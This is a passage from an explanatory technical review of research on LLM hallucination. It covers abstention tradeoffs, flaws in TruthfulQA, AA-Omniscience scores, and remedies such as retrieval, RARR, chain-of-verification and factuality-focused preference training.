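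A model can also state its confidence in words. In another 2022 experiment that the post covers, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give a confidence level with its answers to addition and subtraction problems. Its stated confidence remained fairly well calibrated on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers.

### The cost of abstaining

Bang and colleagues also measured the tradeoff between refusals and errors, using 5,000 short questions. The models had probably seen all the answers in training, so every refusal counted as a failure. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

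| Model | Refused | Wrong, as share of answers given | Correct, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of all questions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 43.3% | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 40.1% | −0.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 24.4% | −5.4 |

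GPT-4o has the highest accuracy, but Llama 3.1 405B scores highest if each wrong answer cancels a correct one. Frequent refusal helps only if the model refuses questions it would otherwise get wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet refused as often as Llama 3.1 405B, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

### Which benchmarks have lasted

Bang and colleagues also audited TruthfulQA, a hallucination test that researchers still used widely in 2025. They call it saturated because its questions have entered training data. They also found errors in the test. Most papers use a multiple-choice version, which treats the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. With Llama 3.1 405B, this method marked more than 200 items (about a quarter of the test) as wrong even though they could have been factually correct. One reason is that a model may favor an option for its tone.

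Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. One is that recreational cannabis is illegal throughout Asia, although Thailand decriminalized the drug for a time after the benchmark appeared. Another is that there is no strong evidence for the importance of kindergarten, which some research disputes. A few of the "correct" answers are refusals such as "I have no comment". Some complaints about the benchmark are weaker, such as the objection that a question about "big" oil reserves is subjective. But with so many doubtful items, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence of which is more truthful.

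The scoring methods the post covers have lasted better than the question sets. HalluLens splits long answers into individual claims, as FActScore does, and takes F1@K from SAFE. The nearly 40 evaluations listed alongside Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, do not include TruthfulQA, SelfAware or LongFact.

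### Current scores

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, so the net score ranges from −100 to 100. A model with a probability *p* of being right gains *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so answering beats abstaining only when *p* is above 50%. A guess with a 10% chance of being right loses an average of 0.8 points on this test, but raises a model's expected score on most of the tests that Kalai and his coauthors examined.

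At launch, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. On this version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, so there is no sign that models have memorized the public ones.

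The leading models reach their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it gets about 22% of questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it answers about 59% correctly and gets 5% wrong. Google's slightly older Gemini 4 Argon is more cautious still. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the firm's overall index partly to fewer hallucinations. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places among the top three models overall.

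The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that ranked far from the top for accuracy. A model can achieve such a low rate by abstaining on almost every question.

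The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change how two models compare. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But when Fable 5.1 lacked the correct answer, it guessed 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly and Fable 5 answered 22.0% wrongly, so both have a net score of 43.4 when a wrong answer loses one point. With a three-point penalty, which might suit medical or legal questions, the same answers would give Fable 5.1 a score of −4.2 and Fable 5 a score of −0.6.

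## How hallucinations are reduced

Some remedies in Weng's Lil'Log post give the model documents or use documents to correct its answer. Others change how the model chooses words, retrain it, or have it check its own draft. A model can raise its factual precision by saying less, so it matters how many correct facts a remedy removes along with the errors.

### Evidence from outside the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved documents to the prompt before the model answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared biographies written by Llama 2 7B with and without retrieval. This is a fairer test than comparing PerplexityAI with ChatGPT, because the model is the same in both conditions. Retrieval raised factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. Biographies written with retrieval averaged 18.6 correct facts, up from 14.4, but still had 15.9 errors, down from 22.0.

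A model given documents can still ignore them, contradict them or add claims that are not in them, as Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) point out in *RARR*. Their system searches after the model has answered, so it can correct text from any model. In the research stage, Google's model PaLM writes questions that cover the claims in the passage. For each question, the system runs a Google search, splits the top five pages into four-sentence extracts and keeps the most relevant one. In the revision stage, PaLM checks, one extract at a time, whether the extract and the passage imply the same answer to the question. It edits the passage only if they disagree. The system then attaches up to five extracts as evidence.

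In one example, a model wrote that an Indian pay commission was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016. RARR found a page that dated the report to November 2015 and changed only the year.

Gao and colleagues measure two things. Attribution is the share of sentences that annotators judge fully supported by the attached evidence. Preservation measures how much of the original survives:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edits / length, 0)

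Intent is 1 if annotators judge that the revision fully keeps the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Edits is the number of characters changed, and length is the number of characters in the original. Without the second measure, a system could score 100% by replacing the passage with a copy of a web page. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing system.

| Text to revise | RARR: attribution | RARR: preservation | EFEC: attribution | EFEC: preservation |
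|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% → 43.4% | 83.1% | 35.4% → 48.3% | 10.4% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% → 31.5% | 84.6% | 24.5% → 51.7% | 3.8% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% → 28.3% | 78.1% | 13.2% → 48.7% | 23.7% |

Weng is right that RARR balances attribution and preservation of the original text better than EFEC, which often reached its higher attribution by cutting a passage down to one sentence. But more than half of the sentences still lacked support after RARR's revision, partly because RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything, they preserved 88% of the text, so a better system could leave far fewer sentences unsupported while still keeping most of the text.

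Attribution also doesn't guarantee truth. RARR changed the network in a correct statement about where a television drama had aired from NBC to MeTV, because it retrieved a page advertising reruns. It also corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four in a chain of reasoning, but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand.

Weng describes FAVA, which fine-tunes an editor on text with deliberately inserted errors, and Rethinking with Retrieval, which generates several lines of reasoning and picks the one that best fits the retrieved evidence. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to produce special markers that trigger a search when one would help and grade whether the passages support each sentence. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model trained to browse the web and quote pages so that human raters can check its answers more easily. GopherCite,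 the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), backs its answers with quotes and replies "I don't know" when a reward model scores its answer too low. It is the only remedy in the post with an explicit rule for abstaining, although Weng writes that models must acknowledge when they don't know an answer.

Researchers still use RARR and Self-RAG for comparison. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) includes RARR among its baselines, and *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) treats a version of Self-RAG built on Llama 2 7B as a strong baseline.

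### Checking a draft from memory

A model can also check its answer without outside documents. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, prompt one model to go through four steps:

1. It drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York City, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
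2. It plans questions to check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers them: Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It revises the list, keeping Trump and removing Clinton and Bloomberg.

This can work because models often answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer answer. When Llama 65B listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

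The model answers these questions without its draft in the prompt, because models tend to repeat claims in their prompt. If the draft gives New York as Clinton's birthplace, for example, the model may repeat that. The precision of the model's lists rose from 0.17 to 0.29 when the draft was in the prompt, and to 0.36 when it wasn't. Yes-or-no questions worked less well, apparently because models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests.

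The lists, which came from 56 questions based on Wikidata, also became much shorter. Wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The method removed a larger share of the wrong names (77%) than of the correct ones (36%), but much of the gain came from listing fewer names.

Other tests showed a smaller loss of correct answers, or none. For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues added a step that compares each verification answer with the draft. Factual precision rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These averages imply that errors fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while correct facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. On 418 closed-book questions with several answers each, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

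Chain-of-verification (CoVe) can't supply facts that the model never learned, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, did better on the rarest facts. RECITE has the model recite a relevant passage from memory before it answers.

### Changing how the model produces text

Nucleus sampling, a common way to choose words, picks each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, suspected that this randomness does more harm late in a sentence. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false, but the words that follow can. Their factual-nucleus sampling shrinks *p* with each token *t* and resets it at the start of every sentence:

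p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

With *p* and λ at 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, the sampling threshold falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the floor at the twelfth. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this decay reduced the share of names missing from the matching Wikipedia article from 52.4% to 42.1%. Always choosing the most likely token lowered the share further, to 39.9%, but made the text far more repetitive.

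Inference-time intervention changes the model's internal activity as it writes. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head (a unit in an attention layer) to tell true answers from false ones. They then shifted the output of the most informative heads in the direction associated with truth. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a small model from 2023, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. But stronger shifts made answers less helpful, and TruthfulQA counts refusals as truthful. The researchers also used TruthfulQA questions to find the heads, and they report smaller gains on three other benchmarks.

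### Training a model to prefer accurate answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made accuracy the goal of preference training. They had a model write ten short biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question, then scored every response automatically. They paired responses to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, so ten biographies of one person gave up to 45 pairs.

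With a reference source, the score is the answer's FActScore, checked against Wikipedia. Without one, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A model responds to the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the fraction of responses that give the most common answer. If 16 responses are "cello", the score is 0.8. The method doesn't check whether the most common answer matches the claim, so a biography's claim that Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist would also score 0.8.

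The researchers then trained the model with DPO, which minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and π₀ stands for the same probabilities in a frozen copy of the model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the copy.

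| Llama 2 7B | Biographies: correct / wrong facts | Biographies: precision | Medical: correct / wrong facts | Medical: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Factuality tuning with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Factuality tuning without a reference | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

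Tuning with Wikipedia reduced errors and increased the number of correct facts compared with supervised fine-tuning, so the model didn't make fewer errors simply by saying less. It also outperformed inference-time intervention on both tasks. Because FActScore was both the training signal and the test, Tian and colleagues also asked people to check answers from the older Llama 1. These reviewers found that accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%.

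The version without a reference was less dependable. In Llama 1, it raised the number of wrong medical facts per answer from 6.3 to 6.9, although Tian and colleagues conclude that both versions reliably reduce errors.

### Why better training answers can make a model worse

FLAME first trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with retrieval over those it wrote unaided, because retrieval makes biographies more accurate. After this training, the model's factual precision without retrieval was only 23.5%, and it made 34.9 errors per biography. Precision was 41.6% when the model wrote both answers in each pair unaided and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred.

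Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text contained facts the model didn't know, so the training encouraged it to make unfamiliar claims without the supporting documents. This agrees with what Gekhman and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning. The model may also have learned to write in more detail, since it produced about 48 facts per biography, compared with about 35 in the biographies written with retrieval.

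Weng writes that FLAME's supervised stage aims for training data more factual than the model's own output. That was the premise of the pilot study, but the results contradicted it. In the final method, a model first identifies which instructions need factual answers. Supervised training uses the pretrained model's own answers for those instructions and human-written answers for the rest. Preference training then combines ordinary pairs, chosen for helpfulness, with pairs chosen for accuracy. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the answer to one from the model with ordinary preference training.

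| Training | Precision on biographies | Correct facts | Errors | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| With ordinary preference training | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| With preference training for accuracy only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Ordinary preference training made the biographies about a fifth longer, adding 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 errors to each. The helpfulness score is higher for detailed answers, and a model that adds detail soon goes beyond what it has learned well. FLAME kept the added detail and removed most of the added errors.

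Citing FLAME, Weng says RLHF makes factuality worse because human feedback often favors longer answers. In FLAME's experiment, though, the fine-tuned model, not people, judged which answers were more helpful. The effect also varies. On another set of factual instructions, ordinary preference training raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6%, although the number of errors still grew. Meta did use human feedback for its chat models, but the evidence on their factuality is mixed. The 70B version scored only 33.2% on FLAME's biographies, while in Tian and colleagues' test the 7B version was more accurate than a model with supervised fine-tuning alone.

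Later methods try to make the training signal more precise. A preferred answer can still contain false sentences, which DPO would make more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer true or false and uses these labels to correct cases where the preferred answer is the less factual one.

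### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Weng repeats the chain-of-verification paper's finding that instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting do not reduce hallucination. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests, and chain-of-thought prompting asks it to reason step by step before answering.

Dhuliawala and colleagues provide weak evidence on instruction tuning. They compared Llama 2 70B Chat with Llama 65B, an older model without such tuning. The older model did better, but it had three worked examples in its prompt and the chat model had none. FLAME offers a closer comparison because it starts from a single pretrained model. With five examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B scored 53.1% on biographies. After supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, it scored 44.7%, and its errors rose from 13.5 to 26.8 per biography. Weng's remark on instruction tuning understates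 the problem for that model.

To test chain-of-thought prompting, Dhuliawala and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the chat model's prompt. Precision on the Wikidata lists fell from 0.12 to 0.08, and the biography score barely changed. The test is fair for that prompt and that 2023 model, but it provides little evidence about newer reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

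Research in 2025 nevertheless found high hallucination rates in reasoning models too. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the problem in its title, and *KnowRL* (2025) aims to reduce it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on six sets of prompts for long answers. It suggests a likely cause, which is that the models' reinforcement learning mainly rewarded success in areas such as math and coding and neglected factuality.

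All three papers propose adding factuality to the reward. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, a language model checks whether evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, and the reward combines these checks with the correctness of the final answer. A correct answer reached through false claims therefore receives a lower reward. *KnowRL* compares several chains of reasoning and makes those with above-average factual support more likely. It also aims to teach the model to recognize the limits of its knowledge.

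Long answers are harder to reward. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each new answer during training, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* notes that one recent checker can take several minutes per answer. It also warns that rewarding factuality alone can have unintended results. One obvious risk is that the model will say very little. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) guards against this by training on a version of F1@K with K set to 100. An answer counts as a good example only if it scores above 0.75, so even one with no errors must contain more than 60 facts.
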